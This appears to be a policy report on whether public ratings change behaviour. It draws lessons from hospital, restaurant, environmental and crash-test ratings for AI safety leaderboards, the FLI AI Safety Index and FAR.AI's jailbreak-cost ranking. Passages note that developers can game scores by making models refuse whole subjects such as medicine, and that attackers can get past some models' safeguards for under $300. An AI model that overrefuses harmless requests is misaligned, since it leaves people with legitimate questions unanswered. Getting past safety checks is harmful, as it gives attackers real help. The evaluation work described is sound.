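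Managers had expected this. They thought the report would affect their hospital's public image but not its market share. A rating can therefore put pressure on an organisation even if it doesn't lead any customers to switch. This is encouraging for AI safety leaderboards, since most of their readers will never buy a model because of one. But it is uncertain how far the result applies to AI companies. None of the hospitals in the Alliance's region was run for profit, and they relied partly on local donations. Patients also couldn't easily switch, because most doctors there worked with only one hospital. An AI company with customers worldwide may care less about what people in one city think of it, and more about sales.

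The hospitals that the Alliance rated publicly did the extra work even though their managers disliked the report most. On a scale from 1 to 5, these managers rated the validity of its data 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 among managers who had received private reports, and those at the hospitals with the lowest scores were the most dismissive. Similarly, an AI company that attacks a leaderboard's methods may still be acting on the result.

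### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers didn't see the results. Within a month the county supervisors voted to have restaurants post the results in their windows. From January 1998 every restaurant received a card after its next inspection: A for a score of 90 or more, B for 80 to 89, C for 70 to 79, and the numerical score for anything lower. In some of the county's cities, restaurants could at first choose whether to display the card.

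This happened so fast that restaurants had little time to prepare, which makes it a good natural experiment. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined inspection results with tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 over those years. Jin and Leslie attributed most of the rise to two changes in the county's scoring rules, which they estimated added 8.1 and 2.3 points. They credited compulsory grade cards with another 4.4 points, and voluntary ones with 3.3.

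Even the 4.4 points may be slightly too high. Every restaurant got a card at its next inspection, so there was no ungraded group, and the estimate comes mainly from comparing the same restaurants before and after. Scores had dipped just after the broadcast, presumably because inspectors became stricter, so part of the later rise could be a return to normal.

The evidence on customers is stronger because inspections came at random times, which let Jin and Leslie compare restaurants that already had a card with others still waiting for one. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Once posting was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Average revenue was about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 a year more than a B, which an owner could weigh against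 the cost of improvements such as a new refrigerator.

#### The disputed health effect

Scores can also rise because inspectors become more lenient, especially when a restaurant is one point short of an A. Jin and Leslie were aware of this, so they also looked at hospital admissions for food poisoning and reported that the grades had cut them by 20%. This became the study's best-known result. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the food-poisoning result in 61% of the policy debates they examined.

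Ho and colleagues also found that the result was probably wrong. They had planned to measure hospital admissions in a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, but they calculated that admissions varied too much from year to year for the trial to reliably detect even a 20% effect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected admissions data from 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used only 1995 to 1999.

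The longer record showed a large salmonella outbreak across southern California, caused mainly by contaminated eggs, that peaked around 1994, before the original data began. Cases then fell for years throughout the region, and Los Angeles County introduced its grades while they were still falling. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which never had the outbreak, so the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the grades. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County, compared with 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

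Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test by applying the original method to the other southern counties as if those had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. The method produced an "effect" of about 24% there, compared with about 27% for Los Angeles in the same data.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They accepted that the difference was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California, and suggested that its grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Some spillover is possible, but the outbreak is the better explanation because cases in those counties had been falling for several years before the grades existed.

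Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the effects on inspection scores and revenue, and gave no reason to doubt them. But the fall in food poisoning was also the main evidence that inspectors hadn't just become more lenient. Without it, the higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. Inspectors elsewhere have been inconsistent. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho, drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, his research found grade inflation in San Diego and large differences between inspectors in New York.

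If AI safety scores rise after a leaderboard appears, the leaderboard's makers will face the same question with less evidence to answer it. Los Angeles had decades of hospital records to check the grades against, and still no one noticed the mistake for more than 15 years.

### Environmental ratings

Restaurant grades warn the people who would fall ill. Pollution is closer to AI because much of its harm falls on people who never bought the product. KLD Research & Analytics, a US firm, rated large companies on their environmental and social conduct, mainly for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. After KLD extended its ratings to more companies, *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) compared newly rated firms with similar firms that KLD still didn't cover. Firms that received poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than both unrated firms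 and those with better ratings.

Chatterji and Toffel had predicted that poorly rated firms would respond most strongly if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Many of them could improve cheaply. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) lists steps that companies had taken to cut emissions quickly. One chemicals firm had supervisors check for leaks every four hours. A metals manufacturer replaced a toxic solvent with a water-based cleaner, and an electrical firm wasted less copper by cutting its wire more precisely. Some of these steps save money. A rating can evidently make a firm safer without a noticeably larger safety budget, so a flat budget wouldn't prove that a leaderboard had failed.

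Sharkey and Bromley also asked whether it matters how many of a firm's peers have ratings. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* describes how they compared the yearly toxic emissions of companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 with those of companies that stayed unrated. Firms often cut emissions more when more of their peers had ratings, although the pattern varied with a firm's own rating, its competitors and local regulation. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that this happens because a firm can copy peers that do well, because investors who dislike a poorly rated firm have more alternatives, and because even an unrated firm may prepare to be rated.

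This is only an association, since whatever led KLD to rate more firms in an industry might also have led regulators to watch it more closely. Still, the association gives leaderboard makers a reason to cover as many developers as possible, including those that would rather stay out.

Good ratings may have the opposite effect from bad ones. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports on a study of KLD's first environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings in the early 1990s, in which companies with favourable ratings went on to do worse. Some decline would be expected by chance, since a firm rated in an unusually good year will tend to look worse later. Still, managers who have just got a good grade might well decide that the money is needed elsewhere. That matters for AILuminate, where several leading models already have good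 grades.

KLD's good marks were also less informative than its bad ones. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that the "concerns" KLD listed were fairly good summaries of a firm's past environmental record. Firms with more concerns also had slightly more pollution and rule-breaking in later years. The "strengths" didn't accurately predict later pollution or rule-breaking. Raters may find it easier to recognise a bad company than a good one. If the same is true in AI, a place at the bottom of a safety leaderboard is stronger evidence about a company than a place at the top.

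The most worrying result comes from the Toxic Release Inventory, a government register rather than a rating, in which US factories must publicly report how much of each listed chemical they release. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that when the government added chemicals to the list, large firms reduced their total emissions but didn't significantly reduce the most harmful ones.

A safety leaderboard that averages over many kinds of harm could have the same effect. AILuminate gives every hazard the same number of test prompts, so one fewer bad answer about defamation improves the overall score as much as one fewer about weapons of mass destruction. A developer that wanted a better grade would start with whichever was cheaper to fix. Publishing separate results for each hazard would help if readers looked at them.

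### Heart surgeons and crash tests

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards showing death rates after heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients. Sicker patients did worse, and treatment cost more. The report cards had some benefits, including a better match between patients and hospitals, but they reduced social welfare overall, according to Ho and colleagues' summary of the study.

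The report cards adjusted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can notice risks that the formula leaves out. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are routine cases with a 1% risk of dying. The other 20 have a true risk of 15%, but the formula puts it at 8%.

| | Deaths the formula expects | Deaths on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on all 100 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 58% worse than expected |
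| Turns away the 20 sickest | 0.8 | 0.8 | As expected |

The surgeon hasn't become any better at surgery, and the 20 patients who most needed help have to look elsewhere. This also makes studies of hospital report cards hard to interpret. Hibbard and colleagues note that some studies found deaths fell after publication and others found no change. If a study counts only the patients who had surgery, a fall in deaths may partly reflect a change in which patients had it.

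An AI developer can be similarly selective by training a model to avoid whole subjects, such as medicine or chemistry. This lowers the attack success rate but leaves people with legitimate questions without answers. Counting refusals of harmless requests, as Fortress does, guards against this. A developer might also steer testers away from its weaker models, which a refusal count would not reveal.

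Car makers provide a milder example, in which the improvement was real but narrow. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US nonprofit funded by car insurers, introduced a test in which the driver's-side front corner of a car strikes a rigid barrier. Many manufacturers strengthened their cars in response. In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one would have earned the same rating on the passenger's side.

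The original test did make those cars safer for their drivers. But although the manufacturers had learned how to protect people in this kind of crash, several of them had done less for the front passenger than for the driver. The institute responded by rating the passenger's side too.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent this. Developers know which hazards and languages AILuminate covers, just as car makers knew which side the institute would test. A developer could improve its safeguards in English and French and leave other languages alone. Testers could borrow the institute's method and occasionally run an unannounced test alongside the official one, for example in another language or in a longer conversation. A much better score on the official test would suggest that the developer had worked more on passing it than on making the model safer.

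Universities have also changed their behavior to raise their rankings. Sharkey and Bromley describe earlier research on US law schools, which found that the schools at first condemned the rankings published by *U.S. News & World Report*. But because employers and applicants used the rankings anyway, the schools turned to activities that raised their position, even where the benefit to students was unclear.

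### When ratings worked, and whether AI safety rankings qualify

Public ratings often have very little effect. Ho and colleagues cite research in which nursing-home report cards had a minimal effect on which homes people chose. Jin and Leslie cite a study in which the quality of child care was no different where a free service told parents about it. In *Employers' Efforts to Measure and Improve Hospital Quality*, Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied eleven communities where employers had created hospital report cards much like Wisconsin's, and found that some of the report cards prompted improvement and others had less impact.

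Six conditions seem to separate the ratings that worked from those that didn't or that had the wrong effect. They come from a few industries that differ in many other ways, so they are more useful for anticipating what might go wrong than for designing a rating that will work.

1. The measure stays the same long enough for a change in score to mean something. The two changes of scoring rules in Los Angeles added more points than the grade cards did. When the data company Refinitiv revised its ESG scores in 2020, some moved by up to 25 points out of 100 and the average fell by 7.8, according to *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings* (2024). AI safety rankings mostly fail this condition, because the tests go out of date so quickly. Testers could limit the damage by running the old and new versions of a test on the same models for a while and publishing both sets of results.

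2. People whose opinion matters to the firm see the rating when they are choosing, and can understand it at a glance. *Digitizing Disclosure* tested this with restaurant hygiene scores in San Francisco. Showing the scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%. Most AI safety rankings sit on specialist websites, far from the page where a customer signs up for a model. This may matter less if developers worry about their reputation in the way Wisconsin's hospitals did.

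3. The rater doesn't depend on the firms it rates. The Alliance was a customer of the hospitals, and Los Angeles County was a regulator. AI safety rankings such as Gray Swan's and AILuminate meet this condition only in part. Too much distance has a cost as well. In the communities that Mehrotra and colleagues studied, disputes between employers and hospitals over goals, methods and publication limited what some report cards achieved.

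4. Firms with low ratings know how to improve and can afford to. Hospitals could adopt known practices for preventing haemorrhage, and factories could fix leaks. AI developers are in a similar position with crude harmful requests, but not with models that might hide their intentions.

5. Firms expect the rater to come back. Hibbard and colleagues thought this was probably essential, and three-quarters of the hospitals with poor obstetric scores expected to do better in the next report. The Alliance hadn't actually published another by the time of the follow-up, so the expectation may have been enough. AI developers can certainly expect more testing, but not necessarily on the same leaderboard.

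6. A firm can't easily raise its score in ways that leave people no safer. Heart surgeons could, by choosing their patients. AI developers have more ways of doing this than surgeons had, and no existing safety ranking rules them all out.

Phillip Leslie himself warned against expecting too much from the restaurant results. He told Stanford GSB (2005) that a report card for health insurers would mean different things to different people, because some want low prices and others want the best care. Insurers might also chase the grade even if its criteria were wrong. An AI safety grade has the same problem, because a bank worried about leaked data and a school worried about harmful advice to children don't need the same ranking.

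A deeper difference is that the Wisconsin report counted deaths and complications among real patients, while an AI safety score counts answers to test questions. A rating based on actual incidents would be closer to the hospital report, but it could count only harms that someone had traced to a particular model. It could not count the rare disasters that worry many AI researchers most until one had happened.

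Los Angeles County could also close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row, so the grade cards added pressure on top of a legally enforced minimum standard. A nonprofit that runs a leaderboard has no such power, so its ratings might have smaller effects, and the worst-rated company could choose to put up with the embarrassment.

These studies would also be hard to repeat in AI. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and most leaderboards rank all of them at once, leaving no unrated group for comparison. The Wisconsin design offers a partial solution. A tester could give every developer its results privately, publish the results for a randomly chosen half of the hazards, and see whether developers improved more on those. Developers might shift effort from the unpublished hazards to the published ones, so the tester would also need to check whether the unpublished scores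 fell.

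## What AI companies did after being graded on safety

The best record of how AI companies respond to public safety grades comes from the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published four times since December 2024. The institute is a US nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. At the launch its president, Max Tegmark, said the aim was "to give the public a clear picture" of where the companies stood, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024). By July 2026 the institute had a more ambitious goal, which its two-page summary of the fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), describes as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

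### How the institute arrives at a grade

Staff gather evidence about each company from system cards, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey that they send to the company. They sort the evidence under indicators, 37 of them in the latest edition, which belong to six domains:

- risk assessment, meaning how well the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders check
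- current harms, which covers results on safety benchmarks such as HELM Safety, along with privacy, incidents and military work
- safety frameworks, the company's published plans for managing severe risks
- existential safety, its strategy and research for controlling AI that matches or surpasses people
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

A panel of outside experts then grades the evidence. The seven on the 2026 panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers grade only the domains they know, against a fixed standard rather than on a curve, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each domain and then averages the domains:

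overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) ÷ 6

An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. A score that falls between two grades gets the lower one, so 2.31 is a C+ and 2.28 is a C.

Because the domains count equally, some fairly small topics can have a large effect on a company's overall grade. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If a reviewer weighted all four equally, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of the overall grade. No indicator directly measures a company's safety spending.

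### Four editions of grades

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, covered six companies. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test* called the results "brutal". *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* added DeepSeek, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* added Alibaba Cloud, and the fourth edition added Mistral. The table gives the numerical scores from July 2025 onwards.

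| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
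| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Five of the six original companies had a better grade by July 2025, which may mean they improved in response to a bad first grade. But the institute revised its indicators between those editions, so some of the rise may come from that change.

There has been little overall progress since then. The average score of the seven companies graded in all of the last three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64, then fell to 1.47. Anthropic's score has moved by no more than 0.03 points. OpenAI lost its C+ when its score fell by 0.03, so a change in letter grade can reflect a very small change in score.

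Larger changes in grades may not reflect changes in company practice either. DeepSeek's grade for information sharing went from F to C- to D- within a year, and it seems unlikely that the company opened up and then closed again that quickly. In December 2025 the institute credited it with little more than outspoken employees and some work on technical standards. In the same edition, reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content. Part of DeepSeek's rise probably reflects how reviewers read the evidence.

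### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta was the only one of the eight previously graded companies whose score rose in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute credited it with a safety framework that described risks and threats in more detail, and with paying outsiders who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Reviewers also noted more testing by Meta and by outsiders. DeepSeek's score fell the most, followed by xAI's. The domain grades differ somewhat from this account.

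| Domain | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D- |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | C | D |

Meta's new framework helped raise its grade, but information sharing contributed more. One of the ten indicators in that domain is whether a company answers the institute's survey. Meta answered for the first time in 2026, after the institute had told it to. xAI had always answered before but did not that year.

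If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on the survey would add roughly 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. Meta's gain of 0.22 was much larger, but it cleared the threshold for a D+ by only 0.02, so answering the survey could have been enough to earn it that grade. Answers can also help indirectly, because reviewers learn about practices the company hasn't made public.

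The survey accounts for even less of xAI's fall. Reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team and described "gaping holes" in its testing. They also cited reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors, but those reports couldn't lower xAI's grade for current harms, which was already an F.

Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company with a careful safety programme might reasonably oppose the ban, and it would lose marks for doing so. The indicator has only a small effect on the overall grade, about the same as the survey's, but it gives companies an easy reason to dismiss the Index as campaigning.

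### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had pledged to stop development if their models came too close to certain danger thresholds. By July 2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's revised framework lets it relax its requirements if rivals don't follow similar ones. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its pledge and that Meta had also backslid.

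One would expect this from the University of Chicago's model of a race to AGI, in which no company benefits from slowing down alone. A C+ from a nonprofit matters little compared with the prize for winning.

The panel called on companies "above all" to honour the promise to pause, and one reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. Meta's also rose, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. The two grades probably rose because the new frameworks were more complete. Reviewers praised Anthropic's for its definitions, risk tiers and provision for outside review, which can earn marks under several indicators, while a broken promise loses marks under perhaps one or two.

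Two of the four companies got better marks for plans that committed them to less. This is a serious weakness in a scorecard meant to put pressure on companies. The institute could fix it by capping the framework grade of any company that withdraws a major commitment, or by grading commitments separately from the documents that contain them.

### Which recommendations companies followed

Since July 2025, each edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has included recommendations that the institute says could raise a company's score "with relatively modest effort". These recommendations provide a better test of how companies responded than the grades do, because whether a company has a policy is a yes-or-no question.

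| Recommendation | First made | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta: publish a whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | Anthropic had; the others had not |
| xAI: strengthen its draft safety framework | July 2025 | Published, but with no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about release |
| Zhipu AI and DeepSeek: publish a safety framework | July 2025 | Neither had |
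| All companies: publish a first concrete plan for controlling AGI | July 2025 | Reviewers found no credible plan |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud: answer the survey | December 2025 | Meta had; the others had not |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: make danger thresholds measurable | December 2025 | The institute was still asking all three |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind: lobby less against state safety laws | December 2025 | Reviewers still described both as hostile to safety regulation at times |

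Companies mostly made the changes that required little of them. A whistleblowing policy takes some legal work, and a survey takes some staff time. Measurable thresholds, by contrast, would restrict what a company can do, and lobbying less might allow a law it dislikes to pass.

Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy is the change most likely to have resulted from the Index. The institute asked for it in July 2025. By December Anthropic had shared details of the policy through the survey and promised to publish it soon, and it did so by the following summer. The promise in particular suggests that the survey had at least drawn the attention of someone at Anthropic.

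A California law, rather than the Index, may explain why Anthropic published its policy. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers the most advanced AI models, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. Anthropic supported the law and would have been revising its policy anyway. The law also covers Google and Meta, which had received the same recommendation and still didn't publish full policies. Neither the law nor the Index seems to have been enough to persuade companies that weren't already inclined to be open. OpenAI had published its policy before the July 2025 edition, but only after journalists revealed that it had bound departing staff to highly restrictive non-disparagement terms, a scandal that may have influenced it more than any grade did.

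A company can also publish a policy and still treat its staff badly. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They found a similar mismatch between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

At least one good practice disappeared after the Future of Life Institute praised it. In a human uplift trial, researchers measure how much better people perform a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, with a model's help than without it. In July 2025 the institute commended Anthropic as the only company to have run such trials. By December Anthropic had left them out of its latest risk assessment, and by July 2026 none of the nine companies had run one for its flagship model. Anthropic's risk assessment grade nevertheless rose from C+ to B in the edition that noted the omission, perhaps because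 its other tests had improved, and later returned to C+.

No company seems to have said publicly that it changed something because of the Index. The closest evidence is Tegmark's claim, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may well be right, since managers at companies often see such surveys before anyone outside does. But he has an obvious interest in saying so, and he named no company or decision. He also pointed out that more than half the companies had answered the survey, whereas at first hardly any were interested. That is a change since 2024, although the share taking part has since slipped slightly, from five of eight companies in December 2025 to five of nine.

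### Whether the grades caused the changes

Even if Meta's framework did improve and its managers did read the Index, that wouldn't show that the Index caused the improvement. The most obvious alternative explanation is the law. The Future of Life Institute itself observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU has its own rules for general-purpose models, so a company that must write a framework for regulators has little need of a nonprofit's grade to persuade it.

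In one respect, the law explains the companies' actions better than the Index does. The companies produced what legislation calls for, mainly documents, and made far less progress on what only the panel wanted, such as a plan for controlling superintelligence or a firm promise to pause. If reputational pressure had been the main cause, we would expect at least some progress on those too. But they are also harder, so this evidence is only suggestive.

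The panel also changed, from six members in July 2025 to eight in December and seven in July 2026, when two people left and one joined. Reviewers don't all grade every domain, so a single change can matter. If four people graded each domain, and a newcomer who marked a full letter lower replaced one of them, every company's score would fall by 0.25, which is more than Meta gained. A harsher panel could therefore explain some of the falls in July 2026, when seven of the eight returning companies scored lower. It couldn't explain Meta's rise, which makes that improvement more believable than its small size would suggest.

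The number of indicators also rose, from 33 to 35 to 37. The two newest cover major incidents and military work, and both count towards the current harms domain. Reviewers who graded Meta in that domain cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Meta's grade there fell, possibly because the institute had begun to count such incidents rather than because Meta's products had become more dangerous.

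Most importantly, the institute grades nearly every leading developer, so there is no good comparison group. Mistral is a very crude one, because the institute had not graded it before 2026. It scored 0.33. DeepSeek scored 0.37 when the institute first graded it and 0.47 a year later, after two rounds of published criticism. If grading had a large effect on the lowest-scoring companies, DeepSeek would probably be further ahead of Mistral by now. One pair is weak evidence, especially since the two companies work under different laws and at different scales, but it makes a large effect on reluctant companies look less likely.

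Two cheap additions would make later editions more informative. The institute could have each new panel regrade a few of the previous edition's evidence sheets, without seeing the old marks, to measure how much stricter or more lenient the reviewers had become. It could also collect evidence on several smaller developers for a year or two before grading them in public, to see how much progress companies make when nobody is grading them.

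### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French company that came last, argues that the Index suits only one kind of developer. Mistral releases open-weight models, which customers can download and modify. It told Axios that businesses using its models choose the safety controls their circumstances require, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. "Open, independently scrutinized models are the check on that concentration of power," it said.

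Tegmark's reply focused more on Mistral's failure to answer the survey than on its argument. "We reached out many, many times," he told Agence France-Presse in a story carried by NDTV. He added that he was very disappointed by Mistral's last place, given Europe's leading role in AI safety.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very hard once they have their own copy. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute also told Meta to be more cautious about releasing its models' weights, so it evidently counts openness as a risk. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Such testing arguably matters more for an open model, because the developer can't take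 it back. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

A fairer criticism concerns the panel's views. Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several panel members share its concerns. A different panel of equally qualified experts might grade existential safety less harshly, which would raise most companies' scores. The ranking probably wouldn't change much, since the top three companies also do better in nearly every other domain.

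### Two other scorecards

Other groups have graded companies in ways that rely less on a panel's overall judgement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government, based only on what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

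A zero here means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit, and it may have had good reasons for keeping quiet about its security. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its Index also often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Both scorecards therefore reward companies for describing their safety work, which is useful but easier than doing more of it.

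The December 2025 ratings of 12 safety frameworks, which used the 65 weighted criteria described earlier, were harsher, with scores from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying each other, much as polluting firms seem to have learned from rated peers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use rankings to spread good practice. However, copying alone would get them only about half marks.

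Companies rarely define their danger thresholds in measurable terms, according to both the framework ratings and the Index. These two findings are not fully independent, because the institute's panel grades the Index's framework domain using indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the framework ratings. The White House study is more independent, but it scored companies only once, so it can't show whether any of them improved after a bad score.

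### A ranking of safeguards

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tests models rather than grading policies. In July 2026 it ranked four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that these costs varied more than a hundredfold. An attacker could get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI found no reliable way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same methods would cost more than $14,000.

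These figures are easier to act on than a C or a D because they describe something the developer can change. FAR.AI maintains that defences already in use at other companies would close every gap it found. Alongside the ranking, it published a minimum standard built entirely from such defences and suggested that governments could require it when they buy AI. It hopes to "turn security into a race worth winning". FAR.AI acknowledges that the ranking covers only a sample of possible attacks, and that a model that withstood every attack in the sample could still fail against a more skilled attacker.

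The two low-ranked developers, Google and SpaceXAI, gave little sign of competing on safety, and neither appears to have announced a fix in response to the results. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because some failures are much more severe than others. He added that the company was constantly improving its safeguards. SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, didn't respond to a request for comment. Anthropic, whose model had done well, said the findings reflected its sustained investment.

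The companies may still be acting on ratings they dispute, as Wisconsin's hospitals did, and developers have good reasons not to publicize which weaknesses they are fixing. iAfrica reported that by December 2026 two Gemini 4 models led Gray Swan's ranking for resisting hidden instructions. But resisting hidden instructions is different from refusing deliberate requests for help with an attack, so the ranking can't show whether Google fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI found.

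FAR.AI's earlier work provides better evidence that testing can lead to repairs. In 2025 it tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and told developers about a test of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports that OpenAI and Google made fixes as a result, improving GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is the clearest case in the evidence here of a developer acting on an outside safety test, although it is the tester's own account. The fixes had little to do with a leaderboard, since FAR.AI gave the companies specific findings that their engineers could use without customers first seeing a ranking.

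Google's improvement didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that when FAR.AI repeated the persuasion test on newer models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's had continued to improve, but Gemini 3 Pro had reversed its predecessor's gain. A developer can fix a fault in one model and reintroduce it in the next, perhaps because nobody added the test to the routine checks before release. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear. If the next two generations of Grok and Gemini cost much more to break, that would be far better evidence of a lasting response than any statement by either company about the ranking.

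## What is known about companies' safety budgets

No leading developer appears to have published a yearly figure for its safety spending. Outsiders see very little of the companies' budgets, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI and Google spent more on safety when they fixed the faults that FAR.AI had found, or moved a few engineers from one problem to another. The best substitute so far is Anthropic's account of how it divided its computing power during one week in July 2026.

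### Why a safety budget is hard to define

Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers first developed the method for safety, but that it also makes models more helpful. They see no clear boundary between safety research and capability research. A company could reasonably count all of its spending on this training as safety spending, or none of it.

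Safeguards are hard to classify because many are running costs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes confining models to sealed-off environments during research, monitoring them when staff use them, and guarding against misuse once customers do. The cost of checking customers' conversations grows with the number of conversations, so a company whose sales doubled might spend twice as much on these checks without becoming more careful.

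An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for AI research. Six go to work done mainly for safety, 10 to training that serves safety and usefulness equally, and 84 to everything else. The company also monitors the riskiest 40 units of this work, and the monitoring uses 20% as much computing power as the work itself, or 8 more units.

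| What the company counts as safety | Units | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Only work done mainly for safety | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| The same, plus half the mixed training | 11 of 100 | 11% |
| The same, plus all the mixed training | 16 of 100 | 16% |
| All of that, plus monitoring | 24 of 108 | 22% |

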